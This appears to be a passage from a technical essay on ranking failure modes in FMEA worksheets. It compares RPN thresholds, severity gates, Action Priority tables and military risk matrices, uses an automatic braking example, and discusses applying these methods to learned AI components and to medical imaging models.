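| The car keeps warning of a soiled camera | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Drivers find a dashboard icon confusing | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

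With a threshold of 100, the team must act on the icon but not on the missed pedestrian. Some companies add a second, lower limit. Quality Magazine's *Quality 101* (2005) describes a typical version, which requires action above 100 and suggests it between 36 and 100. Under that rule, the team would still have to fix the icon, but acting on the two pedestrian rows would be optional.

### A gate at severity 9 or 10

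The simplest override is a gate. The team scores severity first and reviews every row with S = 9 or 10, whatever its other scores. For each of these rows, it records either the controls that already deal with the risk or a new action. It then ranks the remaining rows as usual. In the example, both pedestrian rows go to review.

According to Quality Digest, car makers already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 before 2019, regardless of its RPN. The manual that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors shared let existing controls satisfy this requirement, so the rule required a review but not always a design change. The threshold is 9 because of how older scales divided the top scores. The 2008 manual for process FMEA gave a 10 to a failure that could injure a worker without warning and a 9 to one that could do so with warning.

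Quality Digest calls this group of failures the "legal zone" and credits the idea to a 1999 article by Harpster, *How to Get More Out of Your FMEAs*. Harpster rejected that reading in a 2017 comment on another Quality Digest article. He had told users to rely on the class column, which marks characteristics that need special attention, and had derived the class from both severity and occurrence. Quality Magazine also uses both ratings to define its "Safety/Legal Zone", which covers failures with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence from 2 to 10.

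The zone and the gate therefore differ only at O = 1, where the team believes the failure is very unlikely. The zone rule lets the team take a potentially fatal failure off the list based on that score alone, while the gate requires the team to show its evidence for that belief.

A gate also depends on how a 9 or 10 is defined. The 2019 AIAG-VDA handbook originally rated an acute health risk to a factory worker 10 for severity and a chronic one 8, so a gate at 9 would have missed a chemical that slowly damages workers' lungs. AIAG's (2020) errata sheet removed the word "acute" from the definition of a 10 and deleted chronic risks from that of an 8. The same chemical now gets a 10, so the gate applies.

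Harpster describes companies that "adjust" their ratings when too many rows exceed the RPN limit. Companies could still avoid a severity gate by scoring a 9 as an 8, though not by changing the occurrence or detection rating, so the reviewer also needs to see the rows just below the gate.

### Sorting by severity or by class

A team can also keep every row in one list and sort it by severity, using O and D only to break ties, as Wheeler proposes. This puts the five braking rows in the order of the table above. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not set a point at which the team can stop working down the list. A team with time for only one row would fix the missed pedestrian and leave the false braking, however often each occurs.

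A weaker change is to leave out detection and multiply only severity by occurrence. The false braking then ranks first with 42, followed by the missed pedestrian (30), the camera warnings (24), the late detection (18) and the icon (12). The late detection still ranks below a nuisance. Quality Magazine describes severity times occurrence as better than the RPN but unreliable for the same reason, and recommends sorting by zone first.

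Quality Magazine's procedure has three zones. The team works first on the Safety/Legal Zone, then on the Return/No Buy Zone, which covers failures that would make customers return the product or not buy it. Many companies accept the loss from these failures if occurrence is low, and set the limit at O = 4. Failures in the third zone cost the company nothing immediately, and the magazine advises never working on them. Within each zone, the team sorts failures by severity times occurrence and uses the RPN only to break ties.

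The two pedestrian rows come first under this rule, with the missed pedestrian ahead. The false braking probably belongs in the second zone, since drivers may return a car that brakes for no reason. The icon and the camera warnings would probably get no action. Taking no action on the warnings could be a mistake, because drivers who have learned to ignore them may also ignore a real one. The team would need to record this habit of ignoring warnings as a separate effect with its own severity.

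The consultancy Quality-One uses a similar order. Its chart puts confirmed critical characteristics first, significant ones second, and the top 20% of the remaining list by RPN third. It sets no RPN threshold, so a team cannot use a low RPN as a reason not to act.

### The Action Priority table

The car industry had been moving away from RPN thresholds for a decade before it replaced the RPN. The 2009 edition of J1739, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in Design (Design FMEA)*, played down the RPN threshold as the main reason to act. The AIAG-VDA handbook replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AP) in 2019. SAE International added AP to J1739 in the 2021 edition, and Barsalou notes that teams using that edition may choose either AP or the RPN.

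AP has no formula. The team looks up its three scores in a table and reads a rating of high, medium or low. Slides from AIAG & VDA explain that one table covers all 1,000 combinations and weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou reprints it as a matrix, which looks like this in condensed form:

| O | S = 2–3 | S = 4–6 | S = 7–8 | S = 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Low if D ≤ 4, otherwise medium | Medium if D ≤ 4, otherwise high | High | High |
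| 6–7 | Low | Low if D = 1, otherwise medium | High | High |
| 4–5 | Low | Low if D ≤ 6, otherwise medium | Medium if D ≤ 6, otherwise high | Medium if D = 1, otherwise high |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Low if D ≤ 4, otherwise medium | Low if D ≤ 4, medium if D = 5 or 6, otherwise high |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A severity of 1 always gives a low rating. Some published copies of the table give a medium rating for severity 7–8, occurrence 6–7 and detection 1, so a team should check that cell in its own handbook. The errata sheet corrects one line of the separate AP table for monitoring and system response, but doesn't change the table for design and process FMEA.

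For a high rating, the team must take action or write down a strong justification for relying on the existing controls. For a medium rating, it should do one or the other. A low rating requires nothing. The errata sheet adds that the risk and the rating stay the same if the team takes no action, so a written justification cannot lower a high rating to medium.

Action Priority rates the false braking high, the late detection and the camera warnings medium, and the missed pedestrian and the confusing icon low. It therefore weights severity but does not let severity override the ranking. A team that follows the table exactly may take no action on the missed pedestrian, as it may under an RPN threshold of 100.

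The table also gives a low rating to any failure with O = 1, even if S and D are both 10. Quality Digest defends this because, in the handbook's table for process FMEA, O = 1 means that the cause cannot physically produce the failure, so nobody needs to detect it. For instance, a part's shape may stop anyone from fitting it backwards. The defence is sound for such a part, but no team could honestly claim that a pedestrian detector's failures are physically impossible.

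The low ratings at O = 2 or 3 are a bigger problem for learned components, because failures with these scores do happen. With S = 10 and D = 3, the rating jumps from low at O = 3 to high at O = 4, skipping medium. The older automotive scale in the previous section puts those two scores at one failure in 15,000 and one in 2,000, though the 2019 handbook bases O more on the quality of the preventive controls. Few tests of a detector could distinguish such rates in every condition that matters, so one uncertain point of O can decide whether the team has to act.

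Detection can also have a large effect, despite its low weight. The wheel-speed sensor started with S = 10, O = 3 and D = 7, and its rating fell from high to low when the plausibility check cut D to 2. In a Quality Digest example, workers often set the part incorrectly on a drilling machine. An automatic check cut D from 8 to 2, but the rating stayed high because S was 7 and O was 8. Better detection alone can thus lower a rare fatal failure to a low rating while a frequent but less serious one stays high.

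When S = 10, the AP table gives a low rating to 18 of the 100 possible pairs of O and D scores, while 23 pairs fall below an RPN threshold of 100. But two of the 18 pairs reach the threshold: O = 1 with D = 10 (RPN 100) and O = 3 with D = 4 (RPN 120). Switching from the threshold to AP can therefore remove a company's obligation to act on a potentially fatal failure.

### Barsalou's simulation

Barsalou wanted to know whether AP would save work. He used statistical software to generate 10,000 random combinations of S, O and D, with each score from 1 to 10 appearing 1,000 times for each factor. He calculated the RPN and looked up the AP for each combination, and counted an RPN of 100 or more as requiring action.

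| | High AP | Medium AP | Low AP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN of 100 or more | 2,950 | 1,566 | 625 | 5,141 |
| RPN below 100 | 249 | 510 | 4,100 | 4,859 |
| Total | 3,199 | 2,076 | 4,725 | 10,000 |

The average RPN was 340 for high ratings, 155 for medium and 52 for low, but the groups overlapped widely. A low rating can have an RPN as high as 210, and a medium rating can have one as high as 420, while 249 high ratings had an RPN under 100.

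A company that acted only on high ratings would need 3,199 actions, 38% fewer than under the threshold. If it also acted on medium ratings, it would need 5,275, slightly more than the 5,141 under the threshold. Barsalou's test found no statistically significant difference between the last two figures. (The paper also gives the medium count as 2,055 in one place, and the test uses that number.)

The simulation was unnecessary because there are only 1,000 combinations to count. In Barsalou's printed matrix, 322 combinations are high, 210 medium and 468 low. High and medium together cover 532 combinations, 19 more than the 513 with an RPN of at least 100. A significance test adds nothing to an exact count, and Barsalou's test also treats the two totals as if they came from separate samples, when both come from the same 10,000 simulated combinations.

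A more important limit is that the simulation makes every combination equally common. Barsalou acknowledges that the mix varies between organisations, and an organisation with severe and frequent failures will see more high ratings. An established carmaker's braking worksheet might consist mostly of rows with high severity and low occurrence, the part of the table where a one-point difference can change the rating from high to low.

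The study also counts actions without assessing whether they are the right ones. In the braking example, a team that acted only on high ratings would have less work because it would address only the false braking and do nothing about either pedestrian row.

### Military matrices and the authority to accept a risk

The US military's matrices leave out the detection score. In the Department of Defense's 1980 procedure, MIL-STD-1629A, analysts plot each failure mode on a criticality matrix by its severity category and either its probability level or its criticality number. Failure modes farther along the diagonal towards severe and frequent need more urgent correction.

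The procedure's reporting rules also act as a kind of gate. Reports for design reviews must highlight the failure modes in the top two severity categories, and the final report must identify those that the designers could not eliminate. An officer reading the report therefore sees a catastrophic failure mode even if it is rare, but the rules do not specify who may accept the risk.

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, puts severity ahead of the ranking. It rates hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, instead of individual failure modes. The analyst estimates how severe the accident would be and how likely it is over the life of an item, then reads the risk level from a matrix.

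| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

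Someone with the right authority must accept the risk before it can expose people, equipment or the environment. Under the department's policy, the armed service's acquisition executive must accept high risks, the programme executive officer serious risks, and the programme manager medium and low risks. A user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

In this matrix, a catastrophic hazard is rated at least medium unless engineers eliminate it, whereas the AP table allows a low rating at S = 10. A monitor that detects the failure can improve the rating only if it also makes the accident less likely.

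To place the braking rows in the matrix, suppose that the O scores are rates per car on the older automotive scale. Suppose also that both pedestrian rows are catastrophic, the false braking is marginal, and the camera warnings and the icon are negligible. The missed pedestrian has a rate of one in 15,000, which counts as remote, so its risk is serious. The late detection and the false braking are also serious risks, the latter because it is probable, though less severe. The camera warnings and the icon are medium risks.

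The risk level can depend on the unit of the failure rate. If the system misses one pedestrian in 15,000 encounters, and a car has 1,500 encounters in its life in which the system must brake, the chance of at least one miss in the car's life is about 10%. Counting per car instead of per encounter raises the risk from serious to high, and a more senior official then has to accept it. An O score alone doesn't show which unit was used, so the team has to record whether it means failures per car, per hour or per encounter.

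For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces failure probability with the amount of control the software has, because a credible probability is hard to obtain. Software that could cause a catastrophe without anyone being able to step in gets the highest level of scrutiny, which includes analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. A braking system that acts faster than its driver can would qualify. Under this rule, analysts don't have to guess O for a learned component, but examining a neural network's code reveals little about when it will miss a pedestrian, so the scrutiny has to rely mostly on testing.

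Companies outside the military sometimes use a severity matrix alongside the RPN. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* gives an example with five-point scales, in which a failure has an RPN of 36. The failure is "undesirable" under the company's RPN bands but "unacceptable" under its matrix, because it has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 3. The team has to check both tables to take the right action. A company that uses both should state that the stricter result applies, or a team could choose the milder one.

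### Hospital practice

AAPM TG-100, the radiotherapy task group whose scales appeared in the previous section, published a risk analysis in 2016 with a worked example on a form of radiotherapy that shapes the beam's intensity to the tumour. The group highlighted the 20% to 25% of process steps with the highest RPNs and, separately, the steps with high-severity hazards. Planners designing a clinic's checks could therefore see a severe step even if its RPN was low.

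The top 20% of the five braking rows by RPN is one row, the camera warnings. The severity mark adds the missed pedestrian and the late detection. This works like a gate combined with a ranking, except that the RPN group is a fixed share of the list. A fixed share always gives the team some rows to work on, even when every remaining risk is small, and it can leave out serious failures when a worksheet has many.

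The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a simpler version called Healthcare FMEA. Staff score severity and probability from 1 to 4 and multiply them. A failure that scores 8 or more goes on to the next question. A catastrophic but remote failure scores only 4 × 1 = 4, so staff must ask whether the step is a single-point weakness, meaning that its failure alone would bring down the whole process. If it is, the failure stays in the analysis unless an effective control already exists or the hazard is so obvious that it needs none.

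This test is based on the system's design instead of the severity score. Failing to detect a pedestrian would meet it if the camera were the car's only way of finding people, but perhaps not if an independent radar could also stop the car.

Some hospital guidance lets each clinic decide how much weight to give severity. For example, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* advises clinics to consider the clinical consequences of undetected failures when they choose how to check proton therapy plans.

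### The braking rows under four rules

| Failure mode | RPN threshold of 100 | Gate at S = 9 | Action Priority | MIL-STD-882E matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | No action required | Review | Low | Serious |
| Late detection in rain | No action required | Review | Medium | Serious |
| False braking | Action | Normal ranking | High | Serious |
| Soiled-camera warnings | Action | Normal ranking | Medium | Medium |
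| Confusing icon | Action | Normal ranking | Low | Medium |

The gate does not help with the false braking, which happens far more often than the pedestrian failures and could also injure people. A team that uses a gate therefore still needs a way to rank its other rows, and Action Priority (AP) is a reasonable choice because it puts the false braking first. The missed pedestrian then has both a low AP and a compulsory review. The worksheet needs a separate column for the result of that review, with the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, so that nobody skips the review because of the low rating.

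## Should a failure of maximum severity override the ranking?

A compulsory review of the missed pedestrian takes time that the team could spend on the false braking, which happens far more often. Whether the review is worth the time depends mostly on how far the team can trust the occurrence and detection scores that put the missed pedestrian near the bottom of the ranking. If little evidence supports those scores, the review is worthwhile. A rule that makes the team spend money on every failure with a severity of 10 is much harder to defend than one that only requires a review.

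### Can good detection make up for a death?

Quality Digest compares two failures in a factory, both with an RPN of 240. One could kill a customer, but the controls catch nearly all the defective parts (S = 10, O = 8, D = 3). The other causes a minor annoyance, and the controls catch very few defective parts (S = 3, O = 8, D = 10). If each failure produces 1,000 defective parts a year, and the controls catch 99% of the potentially deadly parts and none of the annoying ones, customers receive 10 parts that could kill someone and 1,000 that are slightly annoying. The RPN ranks these two outcomes as equal.

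Srivastava and Sah measure how automated an AI system is by rating its authority to make decisions, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly its failures are detected. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and the highest becomes the system's score, so a low rating can't offset a high one. A system that decides alone (1) and is hard to override (0.9), but whose failures are detected quickly (0.1), scores 1, whereas multiplying the ratings would give 0.09. They prefer the highest rating because a weakness in any one respect can be enough to let harm go unchecked, though they want researchers to test the choice against data.

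Taking the highest of the severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) scores would not work in an FMEA, because it would flag every minor failure that is common or hard to detect. A severity gate also acts on a single high score, but it uses only S, the only one of the three that can mean someone dies.

A low detection rating should still count when someone has measured how well the check works. The case against letting it offset a severity of 10 is strongest when nobody has tested the check, which is often true of runtime monitors and human reviewers.

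### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that underestimates a minor failure will hear about it from customers and can replace the part, but it may find out that it underestimated a fatal one only when people die. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was writing about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, but he presents the principle as an ordinary rule of safety.

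Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions already set their standards by how much harm each kind of error does. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The errors in an FMEA are just as unequal, since an unnecessary review does far less harm than a missed failure that kills someone. Suppose reviewing one row costs $1,000 in staff time and the company values preventing a death at $10 million. The review is worth doing if it has at least a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a death.

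Price's principle supports a probability threshold that falls as severity rises, as in the MIL-STD-882E matrix, but it doesn't support ignoring probability altogether. However, the threshold is only as reliable as the probability estimate that the team compares with it, so a gate based on severity alone makes sense as a substitute when nobody has a reliable estimate.

### Legal duties and the "legal zone"

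Severity also affects a company's legal duty to the people who use its product. A worksheet row with a severity of 10 and no recorded response could be damaging in court, because it shows that the company knew of the danger. Courts often also consider how likely the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. A company therefore has good legal reason to record a considered decision on every deadly failure, but not necessarily to redesign the product each time.

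Regulators require designs to cope with some failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft that loses an engine at the most critical point of take-off. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can still climb safely, however unlikely the failure is. Nuclear operators have to show that a reactor would survive a major coolant leak even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. All five industries the paper compares combine such fixed requirements with estimates of probability. Probability also affects which accidents get a fixed requirement, since the nuclear requirements cover only accidents that experts consider credible.

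Levinson (2017), in *Replacing the Risk Priority Number*, interpreted Harpster's "legal zone" as depending on severity alone, which Harpster rejected in the comments under a Quality Digest article. When Harpster drew the zone in 1999, the lowest occurrence score (O = 1) still allowed one failure in 1.5 million. He included even that score in the zone because he thought a court would heavily penalise a car maker that had knowingly sold a design it expected to kill or badly injure that share of its customers. Two editions later, the industry manual redefined O = 1 to mean that a preventive control has eliminated the failure. Harpster thinks a company can accept a potentially fatal failure with the redefined score, and wrote that one should "never just use the Severity Rating" to decide what to work on.

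Levinson replied that the chart had taught him to give everything in the zone attention, whatever its occurrence score. He compared it with the US Army's risk procedure, which never rates a catastrophic risk below medium. He also pointed out that exposure matters. A one in 1.5 million chance of death may be acceptable to someone who takes it once, but if three million cars each carry it, the maker should expect two deaths. In a later comment, Levinson said that a failure with S = 10, O = 2 and D = 1 would still need attention. (He gives its RPN as 40, but the product is 20.)

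On the 1999 scale, both men would have reviewed every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, so they disagree only about failures that a team claims to have eliminated. Their comments are professional opinions and include no data on which policy prevents more injuries.

### A low occurrence score can hide most of the risk

Teams often know how bad a failure would be much better than they know how likely it is. The Space Shuttle had no way to rescue its crew, so losing the vehicle meant losing everyone aboard. But Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic risk of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches, a thousand times higher. ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA* calls occurrence the most subjective of the three ratings, because teams often have no data behind it.

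Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters most for very low estimates. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only if its argument is sound. The full probability also has to allow for a flaw in the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

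The same reasoning applies to an occurrence score. Suppose a team puts the rate of a fatal failure at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is one in 1,000. The expected rate is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005095

or about 51 times the rate that the team used. Some 98% of it comes from the possibility that the team is wrong.

Correcting the score would hardly affect the ranking. On the older automotive scale, one in a million gets an O of 2 and the corrected rate, about one in 20,000, gets a 3. With S = 10 and D = 3, the RPN rises from 60 to 90, still below a threshold of 100, and the Action Priority stays low. A team could therefore be honest about its doubts and still not be required to act. A severity gate would send the row to review with either score.

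The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. With a 1% chance that the true rate is one in 10,000, the expected rate only doubles. But a 5% chance of a serious mistake is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. A team that is 98% sure of each is only 94% sure of all three. Simple slips are common too. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets, and many companies keep their FMEAs in spreadsheets.

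The true rate could just as easily be lower than the score suggests, but that would hardly change the expected rate. A 5% chance that the failure never happens reduces an estimate of one in a million by only 5%, while a 5% chance that it happens once in 1,000 times multiplies the estimate by 51. The effect of underestimating the rate is much smaller for common failures. If the team's figure is one in 100, with a 5% chance that the true rate is one in ten, the expected rate rises by only 45%. The correction therefore matters most for the rows with the lowest occurrence scores, which a ranking puts near the bottom.

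*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. When an assessment gives a tiny probability of disaster, the limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed.

### Severity without probability

Almost anything can kill someone if the chain of events is unlucky enough. A meteorite could hit the wheel-speed sensor and cause a fatal crash, but no sensible team would strengthen the car against meteorites. Price considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that the principle could forbid almost everything if tiny probabilities matter whenever the claimed disaster is big enough. He accepts that the objection is reasonable and answers that any practical policy has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern.

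A simpler answer for an FMEA is to require only a review of each failure of maximum severity, whatever its rank. The reviewer can dismiss an implausible one, such as a meteorite strike, in one sentence.

A review can still do harm if it delays a product that would save lives. An FMEA lists the ways a braking system can fail, but not the crashes the system prevents. Suppose a new system would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause one. If it were delayed for six months to remove the last fatal failure, about 50 people would die whom it would have saved. In the comment thread, Harpster, who worked on spinal implants and a treatment for late-stage cancer, says the acceptable risk was much higher for the cancer treatment because of its intended use. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should therefore compare it with what would happen without the product, and the review should start early enough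 not to delay the release.

### A fixed budget

The drawback of an override is clearest when it determines how a company spends limited money. Suppose a car maker has $5 million to improve its automatic braking system. It reserves severities of 9 and 10 for deaths and gives an 8 to injuries such as fractures. Each year, its cars encounter 50,000 emergencies in which failing to detect a pedestrian would be fatal. The team estimates that the system fails to detect one pedestrian in a million, which would mean 0.05 deaths a year. False braking causes 80 fractures a year.

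| Improvement | S | Expected harm each year | Cost | Share prevented | Harm prevented each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor to catch missed pedestrians | 10 | 0.05 deaths | $5 million | 80% | 0.04 deaths |
| New software to reduce false braking | 8 | 80 fractures | $5 million | 50% | 40 fractures |

If the company has to address every failure with a severity of 10, it buys the sensor. The sensor would save one life every 25 years, while the software would prevent 1,000 fractures in the same period. Few people would choose the sensor on those figures.

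But the figures depend on the estimate of one miss in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the true rate is one in 1,000, there is the same chance that the system will kill 50 people a year. The sensor would then prevent about two deaths a year on average, and by choosing it the company would accept only 20 more fractures for each life saved. Many people would then choose the sensor.

A review could settle much of this before the company spends the money. Suppose the team tests the system in 3,000 independent and realistic emergencies and it never misses. A system with a true miss rate of one in 1,000 would do this well only about 5% of the time, so the chance that the pessimistic rate is right falls from 5% to about 0.3%. The expected rate is now 3.6 times the original estimate instead of 51 times. Each life saved by the sensor would cost about 280 fractures, and the software again looks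 better. If the system does miss someone during the test, the original estimate is very probably wrong and the company should buy the sensor. (This calculation allows only two possible rates. A real analysis would consider a range.)

The test only has to rule out the rates that would change the decision. It is too small to show that the rate is as low as one in a million, which would take about three million trials without a failure.

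The company could also define its gate differently. Many severity scales give a 10 to serious injuries as well as deaths. If the fractures counted as serious injuries, both failures would go to review, and the team would have to compare them openly.

### When nearly every row scores 10

Many failures in a safety-critical system could contribute to a death, so many can receive the maximum severity of 10. In an analysis of the training process, nearly every row can inherit that score from the finished system. Krisper notes that a factor with the same value for every risk does not help rank them.

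NASA's Space Shuttle engineers kept a critical items list of parts whose failure could cause the loss of life, the vehicle or the mission. Each of the most critical items needed a waiver before flight, with a written rationale for keeping the design. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing all seven crew, NASA and its contractors redid the FMEAs. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) credits the work with finding failure modes that earlier analyses had missed. But the instructions for the new FMEAs greatly increased the number of items in the top classes, and the council expected this to cause severe problems for the waiver process and its credibility.

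According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the shuttle *Columbia* began its last flight in 2003 with 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as *Challenger* had. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person about 21 working weeks. NASA later removed many of them, and a senior manager said the rest would keep attention on the real problems. The count shows how long a gated list can become, but it doesn't show that too many waivers caused the accident.

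Teams can rank the rows within a long list, and they should use a pessimistic estimate of occurrence so that weak evidence moves a row up. Suppose two fatal failures both have an O of 2. The first did not occur in 450,000 trials, which supports a rate of at most one in 150,000. The second did not occur in 3,000 trials, so its rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Reviewers should look at the second failure first, because the evidence allows a rate 150 times higher.

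Reviewers should also consider how many people each failure could kill and how many are exposed to it. A single death and a crash that kills a busload of people both get a severity score of 10.

### Scoring a 9 as an 8

A rule that makes action compulsory at a given severity score gives teams a reason to score just below it. Six Sigma Kaizen, a training site, claims that teams underrate severity to avoid compulsory actions, but gives no data. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens, or whether such a rule makes it more common.

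Developers have an incentive to lower scores. Krisper says that lowering one borderline score in a car's hazard analysis can reduce the required safety level from the strictest to the next strictest, which halves the development effort. But an outsider can check a severity score by asking what would happen to the person in front of the car, which takes much less work than questioning a claim that a failure happens once in 150,000 times.

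A company can make manipulation harder by having someone outside the project set the severity scores, or by rescoring a sample of the rows scored 8. An unusually high number of 8s and very few 9s would be a reason to look closer, although some products really do have that pattern. Researchers could test whether the prospect of a compulsory review changes the scores by giving the same failure descriptions to two groups of engineers, telling only one group that a 9 triggers a review, and comparing the results.

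A cautious engineer may also inflate a severity score, giving a failure a 10 to make sure someone looks at it or because they can imagine a fatal chain of events. This is less dangerous than scoring too low, but the gate then selects many trivial rows. The growth of NASA's list is not good evidence of inflation, because the instructions changed and engineers found failure modes they had previously missed.

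### Closing an item whose severity stays at 10

Most controls, like the plausibility check on the wheel-speed sensor, leave severity unchanged. If the gate depends only on severity, the row goes back to review every time and never closes.

The usual solution is for a named person to accept the remaining risk in writing. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how this can fail. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, and a joint in one of the booster rockets leaked, which destroyed the shuttle. The booster motor was on the critical items list, so the gate had caught the danger. But the National Research Council found that the engineers who designed a part usually also wrote the case for keeping it, and that they tended to stress the favourable evidence.

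The rationale for the motor, written in December 1982, reported no failures in 18 motors: three from qualification tests, five from development and ten from flights. Eighteen trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%. The rationale also cited successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan III rocket. If the joints had been equivalent, those tests would have ruled out failure rates above about 0.3% per joint. But the engineers didn't discuss the differences between the two designs, which included the insulation and the pressure on the O-ring. They also left out the O-ring erosion on the second shuttle flight, and nobody updated the rationale when more damage appeared.

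The council also found that NASA never quantified the probability of these failure modes. This is a danger of severity-first rules, because once an item is on the list for its severity, people may see no need to estimate how likely the failure is. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that all the shuttle's risk assessments were qualitative at the level of the whole system. Severity alone gave NASA no way to distinguish the O-rings from hundreds of other items that could also destroy the vehicle.

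Independence was still a problem 17 years later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme's safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, though they had tools for a fuller assessment. The programmes also funded parts of the NASA safety organisation that was supposed to check them. The board wanted an independent safety function with the power to stop preparations for a flight.

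These failures suggest what the record should contain before a gated item closes:

- the evidence for the occurrence and detection scores, with the test conditions and any results that point the other way;
- a second line of evidence that doesn't share the weak points of the first, such as road data to back up a simulation;
- an assessment by someone outside the design team;
- the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk and has the authority to refuse it;
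- the changes that will reopen the item.

The case for a second line of evidence follows from an argument by Ord and colleagues. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 400. A simulation built from the same recordings as the test set would add much less, because the two could share flaws.

After *Challenger*, NASA required a critical item to go back for approval whenever a change could affect the case for keeping it, even a change in test methods or frequency. Retraining a learned component or using it in a new place should also send it back for approval.

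### Learned components

In the 2019 handbook, O = 1 means that a failure is physically impossible. Even that claim holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord and colleagues point out. For a pedestrian detector, the team would have to show that no street scene could lead to a miss. Touzet and colleagues observe that developers of advanced AI cannot offer the firm guarantees that other safety-critical industries rely on, because the system's internal logic comes from training and nobody specifies it by hand.

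A team can sometimes claim O = 1 for the harm if something other than the model prevents it. For example, a robot arm behind a locked fence cannot hit a visitor, even if its camera fails to recognise people. The claim depends on the fence and on the lock that stops the arm when someone opens the gate, so the reviewer should inspect both.

The case for an override is stronger for a learned component than for most hardware, because the component's occurrence score may be wrong by a large factor and a monitor with similar weaknesses may not catch its failures. But an override is also harder to apply in practice, because one detector can have dozens of rows with a severity of 10, and frequent retraining keeps reopening them. A team can manage this by reviewing related rows together. For example, one careful test at night could provide evidence for every row in which darkness causes a miss.

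*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) applies a severity gate to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using four severity levels adapted from MIL-STD-882E. People must examine every catastrophic or critical failure and a sample of the marginal ones, while software handles the negligible ones. The scheme leaves out the probability half of the standard's risk matrix, which is reasonable because the failures have already happened. Its weakness is that software also assigns the severity levels. If the software rates a catastrophic failure as marginal, a person will see it only if it is in the sample, so the team needs to measure how often the software makes that mistake.

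### When an override helps and when it harms

An override is most useful when a fatal failure ranks low because of a guess, or because of tests that could easily have missed the problem. This often happens with new learned components and with systems moved to new operating conditions. The reviewers need enough time to examine each row and the power to order a test, delay a release or refuse the risk. If they could only sign a form, the review would make no difference. In the budget example, they could change the decision by ordering 3,000 trials.

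Overriding the ranking does harm when it commits money before anyone has compared the alternatives, as happened when the company bought the sensor based on the original estimate. It also wastes time when good data already show that the failure is rare, as with a wheel-speed sensor that has a long service record in millions of similar cars. In such cases, the ordinary comparison of likely harm and cost will usually direct the money better, and the review can be brief.

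If a severity gate applies to most of the failure modes in the worksheet, it needs a narrower definition or more reviewers. Otherwise the people responsible will sign hundreds of acceptances without reading them properly, and the company won't know which of the fatal failures it has accepted are likely to happen.

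## What have published analyses of AI systems found?

Most analyses of AI systems published with individual scores come from radiotherapy, where the TG-100 task group recommends a risk analysis for every new device. Comparable worksheets for cars, aircraft and robots are hard to find. The radiotherapy teams found weaknesses, and several changed their software or procedures in response. In their worksheets, an RPN threshold and a severity gate often select different failures.

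### A model that helps physicians read scans

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) is the journal version of the 2022 paper on medical machine learning discussed earlier. In it, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi analyse a clinic where a model marks tumours or outlines organs on a scan and physicians use the result to choose a treatment. They call their worksheet "simplified", and its scores are again only illustrative.

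The worksheet has 12 rows. The table shows the eight with the highest severity, and the other four have RPNs of 30 or less. The last column applies the car industry's Action Priority table, which Mercolli and colleagues did not use and which is designed for different scales.

| Failure mode | Cause | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model prediction | Non-robust model | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 | Medium |
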